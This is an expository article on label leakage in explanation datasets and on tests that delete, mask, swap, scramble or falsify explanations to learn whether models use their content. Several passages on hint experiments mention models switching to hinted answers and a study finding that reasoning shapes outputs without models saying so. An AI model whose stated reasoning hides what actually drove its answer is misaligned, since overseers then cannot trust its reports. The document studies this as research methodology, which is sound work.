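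The share of words highlighted is another clue to the label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) report in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that annotators highlighted nearly 40% of the words in entailment pairs and only 16% in neutral pairs. The contrast is greater in WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. They highlighted 35% of the words in comments labelled as attacks and less than 5% in the rest, so a comment with no highlights is almost certainly not an attack.

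Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested BERT on only the words that people highlighted. After training on both highlighted words and full texts, BERT scored nearly 100% on the highlighted words in e-SNLI, which they say is "probably" due to label leakage. Without training on the highlighted words, it did worse on them than on the full text.

They argue that these two tests err in opposite directions. A model trained only on complete sentences may do badly on fragments because they are unfamiliar, so the test underestimates how informative the highlights are. A model trained on the fragments may learn the annotators' habits, so the test overestimates how informative the highlights are. For e-SNLI, the true value could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range.

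Their result on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, is easier to interpret. BERT trained on full passages scored 68% when tested on full passages and 74% when tested on only the sentences that people had marked as necessary. It could not have learned in training to infer answers from which sentences were marked, so the extra 6 points probably come from removing irrelevant text.

### What people could tell from the explanations

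Sun and colleagues ran several studies to test whether CoS-E and ECQA explanations leak answers and whether they add background knowledge. Mechanical Turk workers judged explanations for the five-option questions. Three workers assessed each item, and the majority judgment was used.

| Result | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Workers judged that the explanation leaks the answer | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Workers judged that it adds background knowledge | 30.0% | 85.8% |
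| Workers found the answer without seeing the question | 43.0% | 78.0% |
| Workers preferred it to an empty restatement | 3% | 73% |

The first two rows come from 120 questions. Workers saw the question, the correct answer and both explanations. Their agreement on leakage was weak, evidently because what counts as leakage is a matter of judgement. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for ECQA and 0.30 for CoS-E.

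The evidence in the third row is stronger. Workers saw only the explanation and the options for 100 questions, and could choose "can't say" if they had no basis for an answer. Kappa was 0.73, and the results are close to those in the first row. People could answer nearly four in five questions from the ECQA explanation alone.

For the last row, Sun and colleagues wrote an empty restatement for each of 100 questions and asked workers which text they would use to explain the answer to someone such as a child or a foreigner. For ECQA, they added a second sentence that merely denied the other options. Workers usually preferred the real ECQA explanation. In the CoS-E comparisons, they rejected both texts 92% of the time and chose the empty restatement slightly more often than the real explanation, 5% against 3%.

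So ECQA, the better dataset, also leaks more. Its annotators had to explain every option, which led them to include more knowledge and to identify the correct option more clearly. Choosing a dataset because people find its explanations helpful will not reduce leakage, and may increase it.

This study's tables are a better source for its figures than its abstract or introduction, which disagree. According to the abstract, 88% of ECQA explanations contain background knowledge and 93% of CoS-E explanations lack it. According to the introduction, the ECQA figure is 93%, and only 12% of CoS-E explanations add information. Neither pair matches the 85.8% and 30.0% from the human study.

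### Sorting 1,221 explanations

One of the researchers also sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge. Three co-authors checked a sample of 100, and agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for leakage and 0.65 for background knowledge.

Most explanations that neither give away the answer nor inform are useless. One worker explained why a person would like a large house with "This word is most relevant". The misspelled sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears 119 times, making up almost 10% of the set, although it suits only one of the questions. Sun and colleagues suspect that it was a default placeholder.

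The next table gives T5's accuracy in each group when it receives the question, the options and the CoS-E explanation. The three accuracy columns differ in how many training questions came with an explanation.

| Type of explanation | Number | None in training | 5% in training | All in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.68% | 59.89% | 71.19% |
| Background knowledge and leak | 82 | 46.34% | 87.40% | 97.56% |
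| Neither | 533 | 45.97% | 54.72% | 57.97% |
| Leak, no background knowledge | 547 | 46.80% | 89.03% | 96.34% |
| All explanations | 1,221 | 46.11% | 72.53% | 78.46% |

T5's baseline accuracy, with no explanations in training or testing, was 57.00%. Just over half of the explanations (629) leak the answer. A program that took the answers from those explanations and guessed the rest would score about 61% without reading any of the questions.

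After training on all the explanations, T5 answered about 607 of the 629 questions with leaking explanations correctly (97%), compared with 351 of the other 592 (59%). Sun and colleagues don't give the baseline accuracy for each group. If it was 57% in every group, leaking explanations account for about 95% of the total improvement.

Background knowledge made little difference once the explanation leaked the answer. T5 did about equally well with explanations that only leaked the answer, such as "discount shop retail shop" for why a cheap book will be in a discount store, and with explanations that also contained a useful fact. T5 may still have used the facts, but accuracy was above 96% in both groups, so they could barely have raised it.

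### The gains of 47% and 57%

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that T5 improves by 47.22% with CoS-E explanations and by 57.14% with ECQA explanations when only 5% of the training questions include one. They present these figures, which need careful reading, as gains that remain after controlling for explanations that leak the answer without adding knowledge.

The 47.22% comes from the group of 59 explanations with background knowledge and no leak. It is a relative increase, from 40.68% to 59.89%:

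$$\frac{59.89 - 40.68}{40.68} = 47.22\%.$$

The gain is 19.2 percentage points, or about 11 of the 59 questions. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error on the higher score is roughly 12 points.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The 40.68% is the score of a T5 model that was never trained on explanations but received them in the test. Across all 1,221 questions, adding the CoS-E explanation reduced this model's accuracy from 57.00% to 46.11%. Part of the 47.22% therefore reflects T5 learning to handle an extra input field.

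A fairer comparison would use T5's accuracy on the same 59 questions without explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. If that accuracy was 57%, the gain from training on 5% of the explanations is about 3 points, or fewer than two questions. Training on all the explanations gives a more promising 71.19%, or 42 correct answers, compared with about 34 at 57%. This is some evidence that T5 used the content of the explanations, but the sample is very small.

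The "no leak" label also depends on what a person would notice. Sun and colleagues illustrate this group with the explanation about the punctured basketball. It gives a real reason, but it shares the word "air" with only the correct option, "full of air", so a program that only matches words would also get the answer right.

The 57.14% for ECQA is the relative increase from 54.95% to 86.35%. The weak baseline matters less here, because 86.35% is still 29 points above the 57.00% that T5 scores with the question alone. But the test used all the ECQA explanations and changed only the order of their sentences. Workers had judged that 83.3% of a sample of these explanations leak the answer, and shuffling the sentences doesn't remove it. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the increase comes from background knowledge and how much from leaked answers.

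### A test with statements that don't leak

Sun and colleagues recognised that leakage might remain in ECQA, so they repeated the experiment on QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how quantities relate. One question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. The accompanying statement is that a denser substance is heavier than an equal volume of a less dense one.

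Like "A woman is a person", this statement supports different answers to different questions. If the question compared a box of bricks with a box of feathers, the answer would change from "lighter" to "heavier". The word-matching program would get the original question wrong because "heavier" appears in the statement. To benefit from the statement, a model has to work out which box holds the denser material.

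| Training questions with a statement | T5's accuracy when given the statement |
|---|---|
| None | 38.27% |
| 5% | 67.86% |
| 10% | 70.58% |
| 20% | 69.73% |
| 30% | 71.51% |
| 100% | 81.51% |

T5 scored 70.88% on the 783 test questions when trained and tested without statements. The same model scored 38.27% when given statements, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. T5 writes its answers as text, so some of them may have matched neither option.

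Sun and colleagues conclude that statements without leakage improve the model's predictions, in line with their CommonsenseQA results. Training on 5% of statements raises accuracy from 38.27% to 67.86%, a relative increase of 77%, which is larger than either figure in the abstract. But this is still 3 points lower than T5's accuracy without any statement. Even with statements for 30% of the training questions, T5's accuracy is less than 1 point higher than with the question alone.

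The improvement is clear only when every training question has a statement. T5 then scores 81.51%, 10.6 points above the baseline, or about 83 more correct answers. This is the study's best evidence that T5 used the content of an explanation, though it comes from one training run and assumes the statements contain no subtler cue. When every training question had a shuffled ECQA explanation instead, T5 could also use the leaked answers, and it gained almost 40 points.

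## Removing the answer from the explanation and testing what remains

The QuaRTz statements did not need answers removed because each one can support different answers to different questions. But annotators wrote most gold explanations for a single question whose answer they knew, so researchers must remove the answer before using them for a fair test.

There are four common ways to remove the answer from an explanation, and a CoS-E example that Sun and colleagues quote shows the problem with each. The question asks in which Spanish-speaking country of North America you can get great coffee. The options are "mildred's coffee shop", "mexico", "diner", "kitchen" and "canteen", and the explanation is "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country."

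| Procedure | What remains | Can a reader find the answer without the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every sentence that gives the answer | Nothing | No |
| Mask every word that appears in an option | "GAP is one of the largest GAP production country" | Yes, because only one option is a country |
| Rewrite the text without naming an option | "This country grows a great deal of coffee" | Yes, for the same reason |
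| Keep only explanations that share no word with an option | Nothing, because this explanation is dropped | No |

Deletion and filtering lose the fact about coffee, while masking and rewriting leave the answer easy to find.

### Deleting statements of the answer

To remove the answer from an explanation, researchers first have to decide what counts as stating it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which gives models hints for maths problems, uses a narrow rule. A separate model receives a hint and the correct answer, and flags the hint if it contains the answer or a mathematically equivalent expression. Methods and partial setups are allowed. If four children share 36 sweets, "36 ÷ 4" would break the rule, but "divide the sweets by the number of children" would not.

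This works well for maths, where the answer could be almost any number. In a multiple-choice test, a text can reveal the answer without stating it by ruling out every other option. *Reasoning that Travels* deals with a similar problem in logic puzzles whose answer is a grid. A model looks for the complete answer and also records when the text first gives each correct cell. For multiple-choice questions, it could instead record each option the text rules out and count the answer as revealed once only one is left.

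A stricter method cuts the text off just before the answer first appears. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* did this when ranking twelve models by how useful their reasoning was to weaker models. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.839 with the originals, where 1 means identical rankings, but individual correlations were as low as 0.608. Stated answers therefore didn't create the overall pattern, though they affected some comparisons.

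Cutting works only if the reasoning comes before the answer, and writers who know the answer tend to state it early. Models can also pick up this habit in training. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* tested models that could not see the answer. Those trained on reasoning written with the answer in view gave the correct answer in the first fifth of their reasoning 45% to 49% of the time, compared with about 36% for those trained on reasoning written without it.

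### Masking and the clues that gaps provide

Masking replaces selected words with a placeholder. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) masks court documents rather than explanations, but its method of checking the masks would also work for explanations. It hid the names of the labels that models had to predict, including inflected forms such as the Polish "wyrok", "wyroku" and "wyrokiem". To check the masks, it reran a simple scan for those names. The scan's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 51.2% on one Dutch task, and on all six tasks it fell to or below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

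*Multi-Legal-Bench* deliberately left other clues unmasked, such as the prefixes of Lithuanian case numbers, so it treats a model's accuracy after masking as an upper bound on what the task measures beyond looking up names. A high score on masked explanations may likewise come from clues that the mask didn't cover.

Hiding more of the text removes more clues to the answer, but also more of the content. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) found that some case descriptions included the number of the statute the model was supposed to predict, so it hid every number in the text. That would also hide ages, dates and sums of money, which can determine which law applies.

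The gaps themselves can also reveal the answer. *RORA* gives the example "A penguin does GAP fly", where the missing word is almost certainly "not", because without it we would normally write "A penguin flies". In pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues.

The number of gaps can also reveal the answer. Masking the words of the options "meow" and "see king" in "A cat can meow but cannot see the king" gives "A cat can GAP but cannot GAP the GAP". The phrase after "can" has only one gap, so "meow" must go there. Masking only the correct option would be worse, because the text would still contain "cannot see the king", which rules out the other option.

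If a program uses the correct answer to choose which words to mask in each example, the positions of the gaps may differ between answers and give the model another clue. *RORA* avoids this by using averages over the whole dataset to identify words that might reveal the answer.

Gaps also make the text unfamiliar to the model. Carton and colleagues mention Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to mask random words during training, which would get a model used to gaps. But training on the original and masked versions together doesn't teach the model to ignore leaked answers. In a small theoretical example in *RORA*, a model does best on both versions by copying the answer when it is visible and otherwise combining the explanation with the question, so training doesn't discourage copying. *RORA* therefore fills the gaps with alternative wording, including wording that fits other answers.

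### Rewriting and filtering

Rewriting leaves no gaps, but it may drop a condition, add a fact or introduce a new hint. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 1,662 draft exam questions that had failed automatic checks or were too easy, only 19.8% of the revised drafts passed. The revisions fixed many faults but introduced others, most often shortcuts to the answer and statements of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

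Human annotators then found faults in 49 of 301 drafts that had passed all eleven automatic criteria. One faulty draft was a question about who was responsible for a road sign. It included the fact that a county's old province name was out of date, so readers could reject the two options containing that name without knowing anything about the law.

Explicitly listing the permitted facts helps prevent unwanted additions. When GPT-5.5 was told only to stay within the knowledge needed for the original question, 20.4% of its drafts required outside knowledge. With a list of the relevant facts, this fell to 1.9%. Anyone rewriting explanations could also list the facts first and write from that list.

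Filtering preserves the wording of explanations but can select the wrong ones. The filter behind Rajani and colleagues' 67.6% result keeps only explanations that share no word with any option. It would reject "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" because the correct option is "full of air", but keep "This word is most relevant", a worthless explanation of why someone would like a large house. Sorting by hand avoids these mistakes, but it left Sun and colleagues with only 59 informative, non-leaking explanations out of 1,221.

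### GPT-5.4's 150 correct answers out of 150

Kim and colleagues published the results of a deletion test in November 2026. GPT-5.4 had written solutions to Korean exam questions while able to see the correct answers. The researchers planned to use these solutions as reference material, so they needed to know whether each one contained enough information to reach the correct answer.

The test used 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, balanced by how many of three Korean models could answer each question. Removing the answer took about 1.5 deletions per solution. GPT-5.4 then received the question, the options and the remaining text, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 97.5% to 100%.

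Chance can't explain the improvement. All 32 wrong answers became right, and no right answer became wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all 32 being improvements would be about one in four billion.

The test was designed to check sufficiency, and it shows that GPT-5.4 can choose the intended answer from the remaining text, the question and the options.

The 150 correct answers don't show how GPT-5.4 reached them, because the only control was the question with its options. The prompt used to generate the solutions asked for steps leading to the correct answer and a brief explanation of "why each other option is wrong". Deleting statements of the final answer would leave the rejections of the other options in place. GPT-5.4 could have reached the same result by following the reasoning, eliminating the three rejected options on a four-option question,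 or noticing which option was described most favourably.

Two further controls would help to distinguish them. One is to remove the rejections as well. If accuracy then fell, the model was probably answering partly by elimination. The other is to remove the question, and if accuracy stayed high, the text alone was enough to reveal the answer.

A different experiment in the same paper offers better evidence that the solutions contain more than the answer. GPT-5.4 rated 60 questions in two runs for how much work it takes to apply the relevant knowledge to the case described. Both runs included the correct answer, but only one included the solution. The model's exact agreement with human annotators was 45.0% without the solution and 69.2% with it.

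Leakage can't account for that increase, because GPT-5.4 had the answer in both runs. With the solutions, however, agreement fell from 68.3% to 56.7% on how specialised the required knowledge was. The sample is small, and rating a question is a different task from answering it. Still, revealing the answer in both conditions is a simple way to remove leakage from a comparison.

### Answering from the explanation without the image

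Another way to test sufficiency is to leave the explanation intact and remove part of the question. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) does this with models that answer questions about images. The models wrote step-by-step reasoning without being told the correct answer. A separate language model, the judge, then answered from the written question and that reasoning, without the image. People did the same for 250 questions from five benchmarks.

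| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model and correct answer | 75.9% |
| Judge and correct answer | 76.4% |
| People and correct answer | 69.5% |
| Judge and vision-language model | 94.3% |
| People and vision-language model | 86.2% |

Sammani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information relevant to the decision. The judge agreed with the model on 94.3% of the questions, which suggests that much of this information is simply the model's own conclusion. The model answered 24.1% of the questions wrongly, and the judge disagreed with it on only 5.7%. The judge must therefore have repeated the model's wrong answer on at least 18.4% of the questions, which is more than three quarters of the model's mistakes.

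They don't remove stated answers from the reasoning, so the judge may often have just copied them. They compare the judge with the model and with people, but not with a judge that sees only the question. Some questions about images are easy to guess without the image, and one of the five benchmarks has only yes-or-no answers, so the judge would have got some right without the reasoning.

In a related analysis of that yes-or-no benchmark, the judge went through the reasoning sentence by sentence and typically had enough text for a settled answer about three quarters of the way through. Cutting the reasoning off earlier would be a useful test of whether the model's observations about the image are enough without its conclusion.

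The vision-language models had no answer key, and a reader of their reasoning was about as accurate as they were. GPT-5.4, by contrast, had the key when it wrote the solutions, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 100% when it read them. The tasks and models are too different for a controlled comparison, but these results are what we'd expect if an explanation mostly passes on its writer's answer, right or wrong.

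### When removing the answer removes the explanation

All these procedures have the same problem. A good explanation should give a careful reader reason to favor one answer, so removing everything that points to that answer would also remove the explanation.

This is clearest for questions that only require recalling a fact. Kim and colleagues classified 7,340 Korean exam questions and found that for 61.1% of them, the fact or rule to be recalled is itself the answer. For example, one question is how many justices sit on the Constitutional Court of Korea, with the options 7, 8, 9 and 10. The fact to be recalled is that the court has nine justices, so an edited explanation cannot hide the number and still explain the answer.

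Hase and colleagues regard leakage as a normal property of explanations, and they control for it rather than condemn the explanations that leak. They trained T5 as a simulator and tested whether it could find the answer from a human explanation alone. It succeeded for about 85% of CoS-E explanations and 97% of e-SNLI explanations, and they count these as leaking. Some of T5's correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If it always succeeded on leaking explanations and guessed among three options on the rest, 85% accuracy would still mean that about 78% of CoS-E explanations leak.

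*RORA* takes a stricter view, arguing that an explanation should support the answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deductions, and that restating the answer makes it easier to predict without explaining anything. *RORA* therefore tries to measure only the information that remains after removing the part of the explanation that leaks the answer, but it concedes that the two parts are usually "deeply entangled".

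These positions are closer than they seem. *RORA* is designed to give a good explanation about the same score whether or not someone adds "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" at the end. It gives no credit for the added sentence but doesn't penalize the rest. Hase and colleagues also want to measure the meaning of an explanation separately from the answer it gives away.

Explanations are difficult to test when the same word informs the reader and reveals the answer, as in "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country". Neither making the model ignore the word nor grouping such explanations separately measures how useful the fact is. A model that has to ignore "Mexico" can't use the fact about Mexican coffee. If researchers instead put the sentence in a separate group of leaking explanations, a model that can already pick "mexico" from the text has little room to improve by understanding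 it.

Leakage is still best treated as a fault in the experiment, not in the explanation, since the annotator only did what the researchers asked.

### Facts that need the question

For some questions, we can make a workable distinction between text that determines the answer by itself and text that determines it only in combination with the question. One of Kim and colleagues' questions is a good test case. An analyst seals fire debris in a heated container and hangs a piece of activated carbon in the empty space above the debris, then puts the carbon in a little solvent and injects the liquid into an instrument. The question is how the analyst recovered the accelerant, the substance used to spread the fire, and the options are adsorption, the headspace method, solvent extraction and steam distillation.

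The correct answer is adsorption, because the carbon captured the vapour on its surface. If the explanation says "The analyst used adsorption", a reader can pick the answer without seeing the question. A reader who sees only the options and definitions of all four methods has no reason to prefer one.

To check this, we can change the question but not the text. Suppose the analyst had drawn off the gas above the debris and analysed it directly. The correct answer would then be the headspace method. The four definitions would still be true and would support the new answer, but the sentence "The analyst used adsorption" would be false.

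Some models may still answer incorrectly when given supporting facts. The Korean model A.X K1 first chose the headspace method, apparently because the carbon hung in the space above the debris. With the four definitions, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It chose adsorption only after a further explanation that a method is defined by how it recovers the substance, not where, and that catching the vapour on an adsorbent is still adsorption even if a solvent is used later.

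That last explanation both supports the answer and leaks it. Its writer had no access to the question, and it would remain true if the analyst had drawn off the gas instead. But it singles out adsorption, so a reader with only this text and the options could guess correctly. We can't tell from A.X K1's correct answer whether the model used the support or the leak. The definitions would have been a cleaner test if the model had been able to apply them.

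By this standard, "The court has nine justices" leaks the answer, even though it is a good explanation. The standard is right for an experiment on reasoning, because a model can read the sentence and pick 9 without working anything out. Such experiments need questions that require the model to apply the given fact to a case, and fewer than 40% of the questions in the three Korean benchmarks do.

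## Swapping and falsifying explanations to see whether the answer follows

Deletion tests show what an explanation contains, but not which parts the model uses. To find out, replacement tests keep the question and options fixed and change the explanation in a known way. If the answer changes too, the model responded to something the experimenter changed.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies this logic to models' own reasoning. It inserts a hint at the start of the reasoning, leaves the query unchanged, and attributes any change in the answer to the hint. That inference is safe only if the model would have given the same answer again without the hint. Models usually generate text partly at random, so experimenters should also rerun the unchanged prompt several times and count how often the answer changes.

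The table shows five common replacements for the hamburger question's gold explanation, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The sentence about air comes from CoS-E, and the other replacements are illustrations.

| Replacement | Example | A model that uses content | A model that uses surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from another question | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." | Answers as if it had no explanation | Picks whichever option resembles the new text |
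| Same words in random order | "good a with indicates friends time usually hamburger a" | Loses at least part of the gain | Keeps the gain if it only matches words |
| Unrelated true statement of equal length | "Most large passenger planes carry two pilots on board." | Answers as if it had no explanation | Keeps any gain that comes from merely having extra text |
| One wrong step | "People hate company, so a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." | Follows the error, or notices and corrects it | Still matches "good time" to "have fun" |
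| Fluent explanation for a wrong option | "Greasy food such as hamburgers often causes indigestion." | Follows it, or rejects it because nobody tries to get indigestion | Picks "indigestion" |

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues added several such controls to the worked examples in prompts for 40 difficult tasks. The controls included scrambled explanations, explanations of other examples, and true statements that explained nothing. Real explanations helped more than the controls, but only large models benefited. In a more recent, similar test, Dhaini and colleagues found that explanations from a different domain consistently lowered accuracy, while swapping explanations within a dataset had mixed effects. Neither study gave the model an explanation of the test question itself.

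### Explanations from other questions

Randomly swapping explanations doesn't always change the text. If an experimenter shuffled the explanations in the CoS-E development set, about 12 of the 119 questions explained by "Rivers flow trough valleys" would get the same sentence again.

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) studies text retrieved from a document collection and swaps it between questions so that no question keeps its own. A swapped text sometimes still contains the correct names by coincidence, so the paper measures how often this happens instead of assuming that swapped text is uninformative. The same check would be easy to run on explanations by counting how many swapped ones share a word with the correct option.

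Swaps are harder to interpret when every question has the same set of labels. If we gave Camburu and colleagues' explanation-only classifier explanations from randomly chosen e-SNLI pairs, it would presumably predict the labels of those other pairs, and its accuracy would fall from about 97% to about a third. This would not prove that the content matters, because a classifier that merely recognised "Just because … doesn't mean …" as a sign of the neutral label would show the same fall.

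Swapping explanations only between pairs with the same label would be more informative. A model that relies on wording typical of the label would still get the right label, but one that needs the facts would no longer have them, because an explanation about knitting contains no information about a woman in a park.

Ananthula and Kumarappan's (2026) shuffled-pairing control in *Decodable but Not Faithful* has a similar weakness. Each example in their artificial dataset has one of eight hidden states, a rationale written for that state and a matching claim. They train a small classifier to predict the claim from a language model's internal representation of the rationale, and the best versions are right every time. When they pair each rationale with a random claim, accuracy falls to between 9% and 17%, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. They conclude that the classifier relies on the rationale's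 content rather than on memorised surface patterns.

If the claims are random, any classifier that can't see them will score about one in eight, even if it has memorised every template in the dataset. One version scored higher on the random pairs (16.4%) than on the correct ones (8.8%). The control shows that the classifier can't see the claim it is supposed to predict, which is worth checking, but it provides little evidence about content.

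In two of their other tests, the answer that each swapped explanation should lead to is known in advance. One test pairs a correct mathematical proof with a rationale that describes it as faulty, or a faulty proof with a rationale that describes it as correct. A classifier that takes GPT-2's representation of the rationale as input gives the same verdict as the rationale all 200 times. But the rationales come from a small set of paraphrases for each type of error, so the classifier could have learned which phrases accompany which verdict.

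The other test uses FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and changes the evidence while keeping the claim fixed. The classifier switches to the label that fits the new evidence about 46% of the time and keeps the original label about 23% of the time. This test is more informative because the evidence is ordinary text and the same claim can be true or false depending on it. However, both tests measure a classifier attached to the model, and the model's own answers might not follow the same pattern.

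### Scrambled words and unrelated passages

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of scrambling. One model wrote reasoning for each question. Wang and Wei put this reasoning, intact or altered, into the context of an answering model, which had to give only the final answer. They tested eight combinations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The table shows results for one combination on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark.

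| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 57% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% | 83% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 98% |
| Original text | 84.2% | 100% |

So the right words in jumbled order give more than half of the benefit, and the order of the sentences hardly matters. T5 lost 17 points when Sun and colleagues shuffled ECQA sentences, but only after it had been trained on explanations in a fixed order. The models in Wang and Wei's test had not been trained this way.

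Wikipedia passages matched to the original reasoning by topic and approximate length produced almost no improvement, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more text on the topic. Removing statements such as "the answer is C" cut 3% to 11% of the words but changed accuracy by about half a point at most, so the gain doesn't depend on those statements either.

Wang and Wei also replaced words copied from the correct option with words from a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy dropped, but the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time, far less often than a program that simply matched words would have. The rest of the reasoning still supported the correct option, so this is fairly good evidence that the models used more than the option names when the text was intact.

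It is weaker evidence about scrambled text. An intact argument contains other information that can outweigh a misplaced option name, and scrambling removes much of it. Word frequency alone might then matter more, because a scrambled text that contains one option's words five times and another's once still favours the first. Removing the option names from the scrambled version would test this directly.

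Wang and Wei suggest that words and short phrases activate relevant associations without the model having to follow the argument. If those associations are facts, the model is still partly using the explanation's content. A jumbled explanation containing "activated carbon", "captures" and "vapour" could help a model recall what adsorption is, and the model would still have to connect that to the question.

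Word order matters more when the model has to calculate. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult maths problems without answer options, the same pair of models scored 11.8% with no reasoning, 36.8% with the words of the reasoning scrambled and 72.3% with the original reasoning. Scrambling preserved 41% of the gain, compared with 57% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that 41% may come from the final number, which remains in the scrambled text.

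### The misleading explanations of 2019

A false explanation is a stronger test than a scrambled one because it gives the model a reason to choose a different answer. Rajani and colleagues wrote misleading versions of the explanations for 50 randomly chosen questions. The model's accuracy was 60% with the true explanations, 50% with none and 30% with the misleading ones.

They also report that the model with true explanations correctly answered 20 of the 35 questions (57%) that the misled model got wrong. The totals imply that there were five questions only the misled model got right. If the two kinds of explanation were equally helpful, a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about once in 250 experiments, so the effect is probably real despite the small sample.

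The cause is less clear. In the paper's one example, the question is what buying products can lead to if a couple is having financial issues, and the options are "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". Rajani and colleagues changed the explanation from "being able to use" to "buying more will alleviate stress".

The original explanation consists entirely of the third option, while the replacement names no option, so the edit both removed an option's name and added a false claim. If the dataset marks the third option as correct, the model could have lost accuracy only because the answer was no longer in the text. If it marks "disagreements", the more sensible answer, the original explanation was already misleading.

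The model answered 15 of the 50 questions correctly, fewer than the 50% baseline that might be expected if the explanations had merely stopped giving the answer. But the false claims may not account for the whole drop, because a model trained to rely on explanations can do worse than its baseline when the text is useless. Testing the same 50 questions with unrelated explanations would have shown how much of the drop depended on false claims. With three options per question, guessing would also produce about 15 correct answers.

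The same paper reports 89.8% accuracy with true explanations on the whole validation set, so 60% is surprisingly low for a random sample. It also attributes the errors to "a model trained on misleading explanations", which suggests that the false explanations may have been in the training data too. If so, the result partly shows that bad training data harms a model, whether or not the model uses the explanations it is given at test time.

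### Wrong steps in a model's own reasoning

Experimenters can now make the same kind of change partway through a model's reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct reasoning from nine open models and interrupted it at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage or the start of reasoning about another topic, then let the model continue. They ran each continuation eight times and counted the model as robust if it answered correctly at least five times.

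The models nearly always recovered, possibly because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had already solved, including 600 in mathematics. A model that can solve a problem is well placed to recognise a false step. The recovery could also mean that the reasoning has little influence on the answer.

In one problem, the task is to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since 564 is 12 less than 576. The inserted false fact is that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. This contradicts the problem itself, so a careful reader would reject it.

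The supposedly wrong step printed as an example for this problem is actually correct. In it, the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. A separate language model wrote these steps, and if it often failed to make them wrong, the results would overstate the tested models' robustness to errors.

The length of a model's reasoning helps show whether it ignored an insertion or rejected it. After an irrelevant or false insertion, the models sometimes wrote more than three times as much as before, and expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped them recover. A model that ignored the insertion would not be expected to write more. But random characters also lengthened the reasoning, so extra length shows that the model reacted to the insertion, not that it understood why a claim was false.

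Paraphrasing is another useful control. When von Recum and colleagues had a language model reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, accuracy fell. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, which may have made the models less likely to check their work. If a test compares only original text with altered text, a change in accuracy could therefore come from style rather than content, so every false version should be compared with a true version in the same style.

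A third reason an answer may stay the same is redundancy in the explanation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) changed individual reasoning steps in four ways, including deleting them, and usually found no meaningful effect. It attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the remaining steps, even when an important one is removed. If an explanation mentions a fact three times and an experimenter falsifies only one of the mentions, the model can read the whole text closely and still give the original answer.

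### Hints that name an option

A fluent explanation of a wrong answer is useful to compare with a hint that names the same option but gives no reason, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If a model follows the explanation no more often than it follows the hint, the reasons in the explanation probably added nothing.

Current Claude, GPT and Gemini models still switch to answer options named in hints. They follow wrong hints much less often than correct ones, and tend to follow wrong hints more often on harder questions. This suggests that their answers depend on both the hint and how they would have answered without it, and that the hint has more influence when they are less confident.

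However, part of the difference comes from the design of the test. A model can only switch to a correct hint on a question it first got wrong, and it may get that question right when asked again without the hint. To allow for this, experimenters testing hints or gold explanations should ask each question several times without either and keep only the questions the model never gets right.

Tests of hints also need a control that looks like a hint but favours no option. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) designed such a control for models that judge which of two summaries is better. They kept the summaries fixed and varied the labels: none, the true sources, the reversed sources, or a credible-looking but uninformative badge. Both misleading labels and empty badges affected how the judges justified their decisions. An equivalent for question answering would be a confident,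 well-written paragraph that supports none of the options.

### When a model can also see the picture

Some of the clearest evidence that models disregard the reasoning they are given comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025) had two Gemma 3 models describe an image and then answer a question about it. In one version, the description was a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the image and how they relate. They then replaced it with a scene graph from a question about a different image.

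| Input besides the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.00% | 45.34% |
| Image and its own scene graph | 44.54% | 44.50% |
| Image and another image's scene graph | 44.35% | 44.30% |
| Its own scene graph, no image | 43.35% | 44.23% |
| Another image's scene graph, no image | 19.05% | 10.25% |

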